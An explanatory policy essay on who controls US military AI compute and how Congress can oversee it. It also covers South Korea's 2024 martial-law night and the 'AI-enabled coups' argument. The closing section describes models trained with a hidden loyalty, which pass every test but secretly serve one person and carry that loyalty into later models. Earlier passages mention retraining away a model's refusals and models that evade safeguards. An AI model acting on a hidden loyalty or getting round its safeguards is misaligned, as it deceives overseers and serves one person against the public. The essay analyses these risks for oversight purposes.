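Whoever controls the largest computing clusters can therefore decide whether the military trains its own frontier model, but has much less say over whether the military runs or retrains an existing one.

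### Who can switch the machines off?

The military gets compute, or plans to get it, in four ways.

| Arrangement | Who owns the machines | Who operates them | Who can cut the military off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial government cloud | A cloud company | The company | The company, though it may breach its contract |
| Private data centre on a base | An investor or its customers, on military land | A private company | The company, within the terms of its lease |
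| Pentagon-owned centre | The Pentagon | Pentagon staff or contractors | The defence secretary and the president |
| Energy Department laboratory | Mostly the Energy Department | Usually a university or company under contract | The energy secretary and the president |

**Commercial clouds** are the most established of these. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion. The companies keep separate data centres for classified work, staffed by people with security clearances. Anthropic could not shut down a copy of Claude after delivery, but a cloud company hosting the copy could stop the servers. So when a developer gives up control over a model, some of that control may pass to the cloud company.

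Cloud companies usually charge by use, so a command can also lose access by running out of money. Lackey (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that most AI software for military headquarters is funded from the same operations and maintenance budget as training and repairs, and that the war in Iran has drained that budget. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells such software and would benefit if Congress added the money he asks for.

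### Data centres behind the fence

The second arrangement puts private data centres on military land. In March 2026 the Army conditionally chose Carlyle, an investment firm, for 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and CyrusOne, a data centre company owned by KKR and BlackRock funds, for about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The choice opened exclusive lease negotiations. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* says the companies will finance, build, operate and eventually dismantle the centres "at no upfront cost to taxpayers". The Army expects the Fort Bliss centre to start operating in the 2027 fiscal year and the Dugway centre in 2029.

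The Army provides land for commercial data centers and gets access to computing power as part of the exchange (Nieberg, 2026, *Army plans to host new commercial data centers*).

The Air Force has offered private companies about 3,000 acres at five bases, more than two-thirds of it at Edwards in California. Each project must be worth at least $500 million and need 100 megawatts of power. According to Freeman (2025), in *Air Force Opens Bases for $500M AI Data Center Bids*, the leases would probably run for 50 years at market value, and the projects do not have to be related to defence. A data centre on an Air Force base could therefore be used entirely for commercial work.

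On 19 November 2026, the Army invited more lease proposals, this time for nine bases including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood. It mainly wants power stations. A company may propose a data centre only alongside a power station, and the Army prefers centres that can handle classified work. Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026) reports that the initial lease term is 25 years. Proposals are due in January 2027.

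The military is likely to give up some of the power over its tenants that the law behind these leases provides. A lease normally lasts up to five years, and the military department can revoke it. But the department's civilian secretary can allow a longer term and give up the right to revoke at will, if he finds that this helps national defence or serves the public interest, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026). An investor about to spend billions of dollars will want both concessions. If one secretary grants them, his successors may have to keep the tenant for decades.

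The tenant may have even more power over the military. If the tenant goes bankrupt, sells the business or disagrees with the Army over the price of compute, soldiers could lose access to machines on their own base. The Army could protect itself by writing emergency access into the lease. But a broad emergency clause would also let the Army take far more than its usual share of the machines, so civilians outside the Army should want to know who can declare the emergency.

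Congress has mostly worried about water and electricity. Representative John Garamendi proposed that the Pentagon study each data centre's effects on energy, water, security, noise, light pollution and supply chains before signing a deal. The administration and some Republicans objected that the Pentagon already considers the effects on its bases and that more procedures could slow the country in its competition with China, according to *Pentagon chce centrów danych dla AI. Kongres chce kontroli*, published by the Polish news site XYZ.pl. Neighbours could learn from such studies whether their wells might run dry, but not how the military would use its share of the computing power.

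### Five per cent of Fort Bliss

The Army expects the Fort Bliss complex to need 3 gigawatts by 2029. El Paso Electric, which serves 460,000 customers, has about 2.9 gigawatts of total generating capacity, according to WTOP News' *Proposed Fort Bliss data center could use more power* (2026).

Suppose that the Army receives 5% of the site as rent and that each accelerator uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking.

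- 5% of 3,000 megawatts = 150 megawatts
- 150,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.5 kilowatts = 100,000 accelerators

In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. The Army's imagined share would be about a sixth of that.

If we also assume that each accelerator sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they perform 10²⁰. They could finish the trillion-weight training run in a million seconds, or about twelve days. A real project would take longer because of failed experiments, breakdowns and data preparation. The Army would also need people who know how to train such a model, and most of them work for the companies. Still, on these numbers, a small share of one site counts as training infrastructure.

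The result depends heavily on the assumptions. At 2 kilowatts each, the same share would power 75,000 accelerators. The site will also start much smaller, with a target of about 100 megawatts of computing in 2027. Five per cent of that would power about 3,300 accelerators, which could run and retrain many models but would need about a year for the big training run.

Electricity use is one of the easiest ways for outsiders to judge how much computing a site does. But officials expect gas turbines to power Fort Bliss, and it may never connect to the local grid, which would leave the local utility with no meter to read. Satellites could still detect the buildings and the heat, but they could not distinguish the Army's 5% share from the 95% that belongs to others.

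### The AI Arsenal

Under the third arrangement, there would be no private owner who could refuse the military access. Through its "AI Arsenal" initiative, the Pentagon wants to build secure data centres at several sites and fill them with its own accelerators. Each would be accredited as a SCIF, a room or building where people may handle the most sensitive intelligence. In the budget overview, the Pentagon also requests regional centres to support "a strategic training core", which suggests that it wants to train models as well as run them.

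Published cost figures for this plan differ. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal, while the budget overview includes a $46 billion request for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure".

The two figures must overlap, so adding them together would count some money twice. Both are entirely "mandatory" money, which here means they belong to a separate $350 billion request outside the yearly defence bill. Only $48.9 billion of that request is labelled as AI spending: the $46 billion, $2.4 billion for a mostly classified item called "AI-Enabled Deterrence", and $0.5 billion for demonstration projects. The two figures would add up to $75.5 billion, which is more than that total.

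The Arsenal is probably the largest part of the $46 billion. Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a law firm's summary, calls the whole $46 billion a "sovereign AI arsenal". The other $16.5 billion may include running costs, which the Congressional Research Service generally leaves out of its tables, and the contractor-owned machines that the overview also mentions. Military construction cannot explain the difference, because all $407 million requested for it in the defence-wide part of the budget goes to missile defence. The $4.2 billion in Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* is the programme's procurement line and also belongs inside the $46 billion.

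Congress does not seem to have funded any of it so far. The programme received nothing in the 2026 budget. For 2027, the administration was relying on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Lackey reports that by early July senior Republican appropriators had become less supportive of the idea, and the House Appropriations Committee called the strategy "risky and uncoordinated". In September the Congressional Research Service showed no money for the Arsenal in the House's defence policy bill, the Senate committee's version or the House spending bill.

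In November the Senate's appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the request into their regular bill. MeriTalk's list of what that money would fund includes missile defence, drones and munitions, but not AI infrastructure. Lawmakers could still add funding for AI infrastructure before they finish the bill.

If the armed forces ran military AI on their own computers, the defence secretary could give orders about those computers without negotiating with a cloud company. That would help the secretary control a disobedient general, but no cloud company could refuse to take part if the secretary ordered an abuse.

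A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the new infrastructure would support AI across the entire federal government (*DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*). Immigration and Customs Enforcement might then use military computers to sort the phone records it has bought. The limits on military policing probably would not apply, as with a borrowed model.

### The Energy Department's laboratories

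Outside the Pentagon, the Energy Department's laboratories have built some of the world's fastest computers for decades, for weapons work and for research on subjects such as batteries and the climate. El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, has about 44,000 accelerators and simulates nuclear weapons.

President Trump launched the **Genesis Mission** by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the energy secretary to connect the laboratories' computers, scientific data and AI models in one platform, and national security is one of its aims. A month earlier, the Energy Department had announced plans with Nvidia and Oracle for Solstice, a machine with 100,000 accelerators at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Solstice would have as many accelerators as the Fort Bliss example, and the energy secretary, a civilian who is not in the military chain of command,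 would oversee it.

The Pentagon can pay the Energy Department's laboratories to work for it, so civilian ownership does not keep military projects out. But a military office has to ask the Energy Department for computer time, and scientists outside the Pentagon may learn what the project is. If the energy secretary refuses, the defence secretary can appeal to the president. The laboratories also depend on private companies for chips and increasingly for money, so a company may have its own claim to part of a computer.

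### Jumping the queue

The government can also get computing power without owning it. The **Defense Production Act** of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept certain defence orders and fill them before other customers' orders. The law suits computing power better than it suits a model like Claude, because hours on an accelerator are largely interchangeable.

Suppose a cloud company has promised 30,000 accelerators to a drug maker from 1 March, and the Army places a priority order for 20,000 from the same date. If the company has no others free, it must serve the Army first and give the drug maker the remaining 10,000. The Defense Production Act protects the company if the drug maker sues for breach of contract. A company that wilfully refuses a valid order commits a crime, although the maximum penalties of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison are small for a large cloud company.

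There are several limits on this power:

- **The purpose must be national defence.** The Act defines this broadly enough to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so it excludes less than the name suggests.
- **The government has to pay.** A priority order moves the Army up the queue but does not get it a discount, so a command with an empty budget gains little.
- **The company must already sell the service.** It can turn down an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. An AI developer that trains its own models on a private cluster might therefore be able to refuse.
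- **The customer must accept the normal terms of sale.** A cloud company could argue that its ban on mass surveillance is one of those terms. The government would probably reply that the phrase covers price and payment, and a court might have to decide.

The president has a stronger power under the same Act to allocate materials, services and facilities directly. Before controlling how a scarce material is distributed in the civilian market, he must find that the material is essential to national defence and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market. Congress must also periodically renew the Act's main powers.

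The Act can also increase supply through loans and purchase commitments. The Department of War has requested $23.6 billion for this, partly to expand microelectronics production. New factories take years to build, but adding them does not delay other customers' orders.

The president holds all of these powers and can delegate them to the officials who run the armed forces. The Act helps civilians in the executive branch overcome a company's refusal but does little to help anyone restrain those civilians.

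### Safeguards for large clusters

**Civilian custody** would place the biggest computing clusters under an agency outside the Pentagon, probably the Energy Department, as the Atomic Energy Commission once held nuclear warheads. That arrangement gradually gave way because the military needed fast access to the warheads. Speed matters less for training AI, since a training run takes weeks and commanders don't need to start one in the middle of combat. The military could keep smaller machines for running models.

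If civilians had custody of the computing cluster, they would have a say only over each new model. Once they handed over the weights, the military could retrain the model on its own servers. The custodian could also misuse the cluster.

**Usage records** would show which office used how many accelerators and for how long. President Biden's October 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the location of very large clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A similar rule for military computers could send the records to an inspector outside the command that used them.

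Such records would reveal a large training run fairly well, since tens of thousands of accelerators would work at full capacity for days or weeks, whereas the load from ordinary users rises and falls with office hours. The records would be nearly useless for spotting a small retraining job. A team might remove a model's refusals by using eight accelerators for a day, which in a centre with 100,000 would be 0.008% of that day's work. The inspector would also need some way to check the records, because the people who run the machines write them. Electricity bills would help, but a base that generates its own power may not have any.

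**Two-agency approval** would block any training run above a certain size until two departments agreed to it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues discuss this kind of shared control over risky runs. The software that assigns jobs to accelerators could require two digital keys, one from the Pentagon and one from the Energy Department, before it started a run of more than 10²⁶ operations. This is easier than judging individual prompts because the software only has to measure the size of the run.

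A command could try to avoid the rule by training in four stages, each just under the limit, and saving the weights in between, so the rule would have to count all the stages together. It would also have to specify how to count an open-weight model that someone else had trained, since a command could start from one with most of the training already done. As researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute, more of those models would fall under a fixed limit.

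Requiring two agencies to approve a run would help most against a military office acting on its own, because officials in another department would have to know about the project and agree to it. But both secretaries work for the president, who could order them to approve the run and dismiss either one who refused.

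## What can Congress see and stop?

The president can dismiss the defence and energy secretaries, but not members of Congress. Congress can also refuse to fund a military activity or pass a law forbidding it, which future secretaries would have to obey. In 2026 its members drafted detailed limits on what the armed forces may do with AI, but none had become law by early December.

### What secrecy does to oversight

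| Tool | What Congress can do with it | When the work is classified |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Set policy, create offices, forbid a use | Details go into a secret annex |
| Appropriation | Provide or withhold money | The public bill shows only a total or a vague label |
| Reporting duties | Make officials explain themselves at set times | Fewer people receive the report |
| Hearings | Question officials, and compel witnesses by subpoena | The committee meets behind closed doors |
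| GAO audits | Examine records and interview staff | The GAO cannot sue for certain foreign-intelligence records |
| Confirmation | Reject nominees for senior civilian and military posts | Little changes, because the Senate still votes in public |

In November 2026 Republican appropriators in the Senate recommended an extra $3.7 billion for launching military satellites. Of that, $2.1 billion was a "classified adjustment", according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. A member of Congress who wants to know what that money would buy has to read classified documents in a secure room, often without an aide who has the right clearance.

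Spending on AI may not have even a vague label, because much of it comes out of general operating budgets, which Congress can approve without voting on AI.

The most secret military projects, known as special access programmes, have their own reporting law, section 119 of title 10 of the US Code. The defence secretary must report on them to the defence committees every year and wait 30 days after notifying the committees before starting a new one. If he thinks some details are too sensitive for a whole committee, he can limit them to its chair and senior minority member.

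These rules suit a secret aircraft better than a general-purpose model because the aircraft is a new programme with a start date and a budget. The notice rule does not apply when an analyst asks an existing model a new kind of question, even one as sensitive as who attended a protest, because the analyst has not started a programme.

Members can also ask to see the contracts. OpenAI has published only part of its agreement with the Pentagon, so a senator who wants the rest has to write to the company or the department, and either can ignore the letter. A subpoena is much harder to ignore, but the majority party usually controls whether one is issued.

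### The Senate committee's text

The fullest set of limits is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy. Most of the wording comes from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Arms Control Association says the committee's Republican majority accepted. Despite these limits, the draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the defence department to "maximize uses" of the new technologies.

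Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The draft repeats the requirement in Directive 3000.09 for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the directive never defines. It adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". "Ultimate human responsibility" is not much clearer than "appropriate levels of human judgment", since a commander is already responsible for a strike he approved without reviewing it.

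The practical requirements are more effective. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control if something fails. Suppose forty drones are hunting tanks when the enemy jams their radio link. Nobody can send a stop signal, so the designers would have to build the stop in beforehand, perhaps by making each drone break off after twenty minutes or at a set boundary. An inspector can check for such a feature much more easily than they can determine whether somebody's judgement was "appropriate".

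Systems would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It is easier to record the data, which includes the images the model received, the model's version and the alternatives it ranked. The logic is harder to record because a neural network's weights are not a list of reasons, and an explanation that a model writes afterwards may not describe how it reached its answer. Even partial records would help an investigator decide whether the model or the analyst mistook a water truck for a fuel truck. But a committee would still have to know that a strike deserved attention, and then get the Pentagon to hand over the records.

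The draft would write the directive's review of autonomous weapons into law, so a defence secretary could no longer abolish it alone. It would also make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for checking that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. Hegseth has already cut that office to 30 civilian posts, and the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. Congress would have to pay for the testers through an appropriation, because an authorisation law can give the office more work but can't fund it.

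A new repository would collect reports of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could reveal that several commands were having the same trouble with one model, a pattern no single command would notice. It would do little about deliberate misuse, because a model that finds everyone who attended a protest at an officer's request has not malfunctioned.

The draft bans the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", a ban that members of both parties had proposed in 2023. It does not ban the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning in a separate bill in June. A model could therefore help write the list of targets from which a president chooses. It could also warn him of incoming missiles, when he had only minutes to decide whether to believe the warning.

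The committee also wants a command for robotics and autonomous systems, which would train forces, write doctrine and use the systems in operations. The Arms Control Association says the draft would require the Pentagon to create the command, while MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* says it would only authorise this. The Pentagon has gone ahead with its own plan, and a memo published on 3 December sets milestones for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

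The president can create a combatant command without a vote in Congress. But the Pentagon is also asking Congress to give this one "acquisition and service-like authorities." With those powers, one commander could both develop autonomous weapons and fight with them, two jobs that are usually separate. Congress could accept the command but refuse it the power to buy its own weapons.

### The House bill and domestic surveillance

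The House bill focuses more on speed. It would create a framework for approving new models and deploying them on the Pentagon's shared AI platforms more quickly, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. It would also set up a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, from development through operation. Since the Senate committee wants something similar, incident reporting is probably the AI provision with the best chance of surviving negotiations.

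Democratic Senators Elissa Slotkin, Adam Schiff and Gillibrand each introduced a bill, and Kelly wrote another with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee adopted substantial parts of the Kelly-Subramanyam bill, but the Arms Control Association finds the committee's text on domestic surveillance less specific than the other Democratic senators' proposals.

A ban on "unlawful" surveillance has a serious weakness, because the agencies maintain that what they already do is legal. The Defense Intelligence Agency claims it can search purchased phone location data without a warrant, so the ban would not stop it. A useful clause would name the practice, for instance by forbidding military agencies from using an AI model to analyze Americans' purchased location records without a judge's approval. It would also have to cover whatever the model infers from those records.

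Naming the practice would also narrow what the vendors' contracts allow. The eight May 2026 agreements allow "lawful operational use", so if Congress made a use unlawful, none of them would cover it any longer, and nobody would have to renegotiate. A clause that bound only military agencies would still not cover Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The armed services committees do not oversee immigration enforcement, so covering that agency would probably take a second bill from other committees.

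### What had passed by December

- **4 June:** The House Armed Services Committee approved its draft, 44–12.
- **10–12 June:** The Senate committee finished its draft and approved it, 18–9.
- **14 July:** Senate Democrats stopped the full Senate from taking up the bill. The vote to begin debate was 50–46 in favour, short of the 60 it needed.
- **22 July:** The House passed its version. The vote was 216–212 according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, and 219–206 according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.
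- **15 October:** The Senate's text was still the committee's draft when Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, compared the two versions.
- **Early December:** Negotiators were still working on a compromise, which both chambers would have to pass and the president would have to sign.

Democrats had written most of the AI limits in the Senate's draft defence policy bill. They still blocked the bill over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). Attaching AI rules to a bill that Congress passes almost every year is usually a good way to get them into law, but disputes about other defence issues can then hold them up.

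### Reports from the companies

In October 2026 Gillibrand and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. The bill would cover companies whose AI deals with the Pentagon are worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It would give the defence secretary 180 days to write the detailed rules.

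The companies would have to tell the Pentagon who can reach their models' weights, how they protect them, and whether anyone has stolen or sabotaged anything. They would also report cases where a model had evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt. At least every 90 days, they would certify that this information was still accurate and complete.

Urgent problems would have shorter deadlines. A company would have to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering that someone had copied a model's weights. It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model, starting when it discovers that the issue is "material". If engineers saw a model get round a safeguard on 1 March, but the company didn't conclude that this was material until 10 March, the report would be due on 17 March. A company that wanted more time could take longer to reach that conclusion.

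The threshold would also leave gaps. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth "up to" $200 million each with four frontier AI companies, and the rules would have to specify whether the threshold applies to the maximum or to the amount spent. A military command that downloads a free open-weight model may have no contract with its developer.

Banks wants to stop foreign spies and insiders from stealing American technology, and the bill suits that aim. Gillibrand also says the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails", and the bill would do less about that. The Pentagon would learn a good deal about its suppliers, but Congress would learn very little about what the Pentagon does with their models. For example, none of these reports would show that an officer had used a secure model to track protesters.

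### Asking the White House first

A company that has worked with the Pentagon may be a congressional committee's best witness. Much of what the public knows about Claude on classified networks came from Anthropic's lawsuit, not from a hearing. On 20 November 2026, less than three weeks after Democrats won both chambers, President Trump made it riskier for contractors to talk to Congress.

His Executive Order 14438 covers any congressional request about a contractor's work or communications with the executive branch. According to the National Law Review's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Coordinate with the White House*, a contractor that receives such a request must immediately notify the White House and the agency it works for. It must withhold any communications that either of them considers protected by executive privilege, the president's power to keep some deliberations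 confidential. The same rules apply to subcontractors. If a company disobeys, the agency must consider whether to punish it, and can cancel the company's contracts or bar it from future ones.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as protection from "congressional overreach". According to the order, as quoted in Head Topics' *Trump directs federal contractors to coordinate with White House on congressional requests* (2026), agencies "will be chilled from sharing sensitive information" with contractors if their communications might not stay confidential. The order also accuses some congressional leaders of "harassing" contractors.

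The confidentiality argument has some force. If a Pentagon official emails a draft war plan to an AI company, Congress should not be able to get around a valid privilege by asking the company for the email. That justifies giving the government notice and a chance to object, perhaps before a judge, but not threatening a company's contracts, especially when the order does not explain how anyone can dispute a claim of privilege. The National Law Review doubts that privilege covers routine material such as invoices and deliverables, and a signed contract is more like those than like a confidential discussion.

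A Senate committee might ask OpenAI whether the Pentagon has used its models to search Americans' phone records, and request the emails within two weeks. OpenAI would notify the White House, which has no deadline for replying. If the two weeks passed without an answer, OpenAI would have to offend either the committee or the White House. Tillipman (2026), in *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority*, describes the choice as one between "an existential risk to their business today and contempt proceedings tomorrow". OpenAI would take the risk to its business seriously because it has watched the Pentagon exclude Anthropic.

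A similar dispute reached the courts in the 1970s, after a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the FBI had asked it to help with wiretaps. The company was prepared to comply, and the Justice Department sued to stop it. In *United States v. AT&T*, the appeals court in Washington at first declined to rule for either side and told the two branches to negotiate. Because the executive sued, a judge could supervise the result. Under the new order, the executive can keep a contractor similarly silent without going to court.

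Employees can still go to Congress themselves. The order does not change the laws that protect contractors' employees who report wrongdoing to a member or committee, according to the National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026). But those laws do not apply to intelligence agencies, so they would do little to protect a contractor's engineer who saw a model misused at the National Security Agency.

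The White House is also controlling access to officials. Days before the order, White House counsel Will Scharf told agencies to get approval before anyone agreed to appear before Congress. Representative Robert Garcia, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, asked officials and members of Trump's family to preserve documents. Scharf replied that Democrats were not yet in the majority and could not compel anyone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026).

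### After the midterms

That reply will no longer hold from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then have at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Their committee chairs will be able to choose the subjects of hearings and issue subpoenas. They have promised investigations, including into AI companies, surveillance and the industry's ties to the White House.

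Subpoenas can be slow to enforce. If an official defies one, Congress can refer the case for prosecution, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute. Congress can also sue, but a lawsuit can take years. Private companies are easier to compel, partly because a federal statute lets the Senate ask a court to enforce its subpoenas against them. That makes the order to contractors more important, because it targets the witnesses with the weakest grounds for refusing.

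New laws will still need Republican votes. If every member votes, the figures are:

- **To end debate in the Senate:** 60 votes, or 4 more than the Democrats have.
- **To override a veto:** 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, or 11 and up to 31 more than they have.

A ban on military searches of Americans' purchased data would therefore need the votes of four Republican senators and Trump's signature, or many more Republican votes to override his veto. But Democrats can reject his nominees with a simple majority. The Pentagon wants to have a candidate to lead the Autonomous Warfare Command ready by early January for the president to nominate, so the new Senate could ask that officer under oath what records the command will keep and who may see them.

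Congress has more influence through funding, because the government cannot spend money Congress has not approved. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reports that in early December, with funding due to run out after the 11th, Democrats were trying to bar the use of federal money for offensive operations against Iran. They could try to bar funding for a particular military use of AI in the same way. If Congress passed a spending bill with that ban, Trump would have to accept it or veto the whole bill. Enforcing the ban would be harder, because an invoice for cloud computing does not show how the military used the model.

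The new majority will not automatically learn much more about the most secret programmes, because the senior Democrats on the defence committees already receive the information that the secretary gives only to committee leaders. A committee with its own technical staff, like the old Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, might help more. Senator Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI but lost the contest to lead the Senate Democrats on 1 December. In the House, some incoming committee leaders are reportedly lobbying against a special AI panel because it would take over part of their work.

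### Would detailed limits slow the armed forces?

Defence officials say they need AI to make decisions faster than opposing militaries. Their best argument against detailed statutes is that Congress is slow and models change quickly. The Senate committee finished its draft in June, and the draft was still not law six months later, whereas Hegseth's target for deploying a new model is 30 days. If a statute required a particular test and researchers then found a better one, the armed forces might have to keep running the old test until Congress changed the law, while a rival such as China could switch at once.

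This is a good reason not to write technical procedures into law. A rule that sent every software update through months of review could leave troops with a model that fails against the enemy's latest decoys. The same argument is much weaker against record-keeping, which software can do automatically. A ban on searching Americans' phone records would do little to slow a battle in the Pacific, although it could delay a hunt for foreign agents at home. Congress could allow for that with an emergency exception that required the Pentagon to notify the committees within a few days.

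Legal limits are only one cause of delay. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) finds lawmakers worried that the Pentagon has not used the flexibility they gave it in recent years. The Senate responds in several places by restricting officials' travel until they do what Congress asked. Senators could do the same to officials who fail to explain how a command is using its models.

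## What if AI replaces the people who could refuse an order?

Congress can spend months on a limit for military AI, but South Korea's National Assembly had only a few hours to stop its president on the night of 3 December 2024. Yoon Suk Yeol, whose opponents held the majority in the Assembly, declared martial law at 22:27 and sent soldiers and police to the parliament building. Lawmakers broke through the blockade and voted at 01:02 to end martial law, which forced the cabinet to lift it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

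### Who refused in Seoul?

Yoon failed partly because some of the people he relied on did not do what he wanted. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) names several of them.

| Who | The order or request | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who had to approve flights over Seoul | Let troop helicopters through | Refused three times because nobody clearly stated their purpose |
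| Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, Capital Defense Command | Bring lawmakers out of the Assembly | Told troops to wait short of a bridge |
| Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki | Drag out lawmakers and disperse the crowd | Responded passively |
| Colonel Yoon Bi-na and six other military lawyers | Seize the election commission's servers | Objected that this was illegal |
| Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, the 1st Corps' chief lawyer | Help set up a joint command room with the police | Reported that the order was illegal, and the corps sent no troops |
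| Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service | Help arrest people on a list | Did not carry it out |

Colonel Kim first refused at 22:46, and the helicopters did not reach the Assembly until 23:40. Won estimates that Kim delayed them by 40 minutes, which gave lawmakers time to get there. But the soldiers still had 82 minutes between landing and the vote, so the delay alone can't explain why they failed to stop it. They also held back. They broke windows and entered the main building but did not fire a shot. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. The court attributed the quick vote partly to the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police, and to the citizens who resisted them (The Korea Herald, *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*).

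The lawyers had mixed results. The 1st Corps did not send troops, but other corps did. Soldiers also entered the election commission, took staff members' phones and filmed the computer systems.

Later investigations made some of the officers look less heroic. Kwak Jong-keun, who led the Army Special Warfare Command, said three days after the declaration that he had defied an order to drag lawmakers out, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). But The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies* reports testimony from one of his brigade commanders that Kwak had phoned him shortly before 1 a.m. to pass the order on, and had told him to cut off the electricity if necessary. In September 2026 a court sentenced Kwak to nine years in prison. Four other commanders received between 10 and 18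 years, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026).

Colonel Cho's case is still open. One special prosecutor did not charge him, judging that he had either been passive or refused. A second team charged him in August 2026 with playing an important part in the insurrection. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*, prosecutors say he sent troops towards the Assembly with batons and did not promptly withdraw them after receiving the order to remove lawmakers. His lawyers say he thought the deployment was a surprise counter-terrorism drill and deliberately kept the troops at the bridge. Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* reports that prosecutors have evidence he told the troops to leave their guns and blank rounds in the vehicles and take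 their batons. He could have said this to prepare them to remove lawmakers or to make sure nobody got shot.

Some of the restraint also came from Yoon himself. When the trial court sentenced him to life in prison in February 2026, it noted in his favour that he had tried to minimise physical force, according to Financial News (2026). Nobody knows how many soldiers would have obeyed an order to shoot. Yoon has appealed, and the appeals court is due to rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

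Many people that night only partly obeyed their orders. The national police chief sent officers to seal off the Assembly but did not help arrest lawmakers. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* reports that he received 12 years in prison. Yoon had enough cooperation to surround the Assembly but not enough to stop it from voting. Software that reliably follows instructions would carry out such orders in full unless somebody had designed it not to.

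### A coup without soldiers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a leader do without such people. The argument has four premises:

1. Seizing a country has needed the cooperation of many people, and their reluctance limits what a leader can do.
2. AI much more capable than today's could do their work, including the fighting.
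3. One person or a small group could control that AI.
4. Controlling part of the armed forces would be enough.

If all four premises hold, a handful of people could take over even an established democracy. There are three ways they could gain the control described in the third premise.

A leader could openly have AI systems built to obey him, and his role as commander-in-chief would give him a respectable reason to ask for this. During a crisis, for example, a defence ministry might rush to deploy combat robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority if they conflict.

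Someone could also train a model to have a **hidden loyalty**, meaning it would behave well in every test but later work secretly for a particular person. Forethought thinks the head of an AI company is the person most likely to do this. He could tell the company's own AI systems to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on until a loyal model ended up in a weapon.

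A small group could keep the best models to itself and use them to design weapons, plan a takeover or break into military systems that other people control.

### Do the premises hold?

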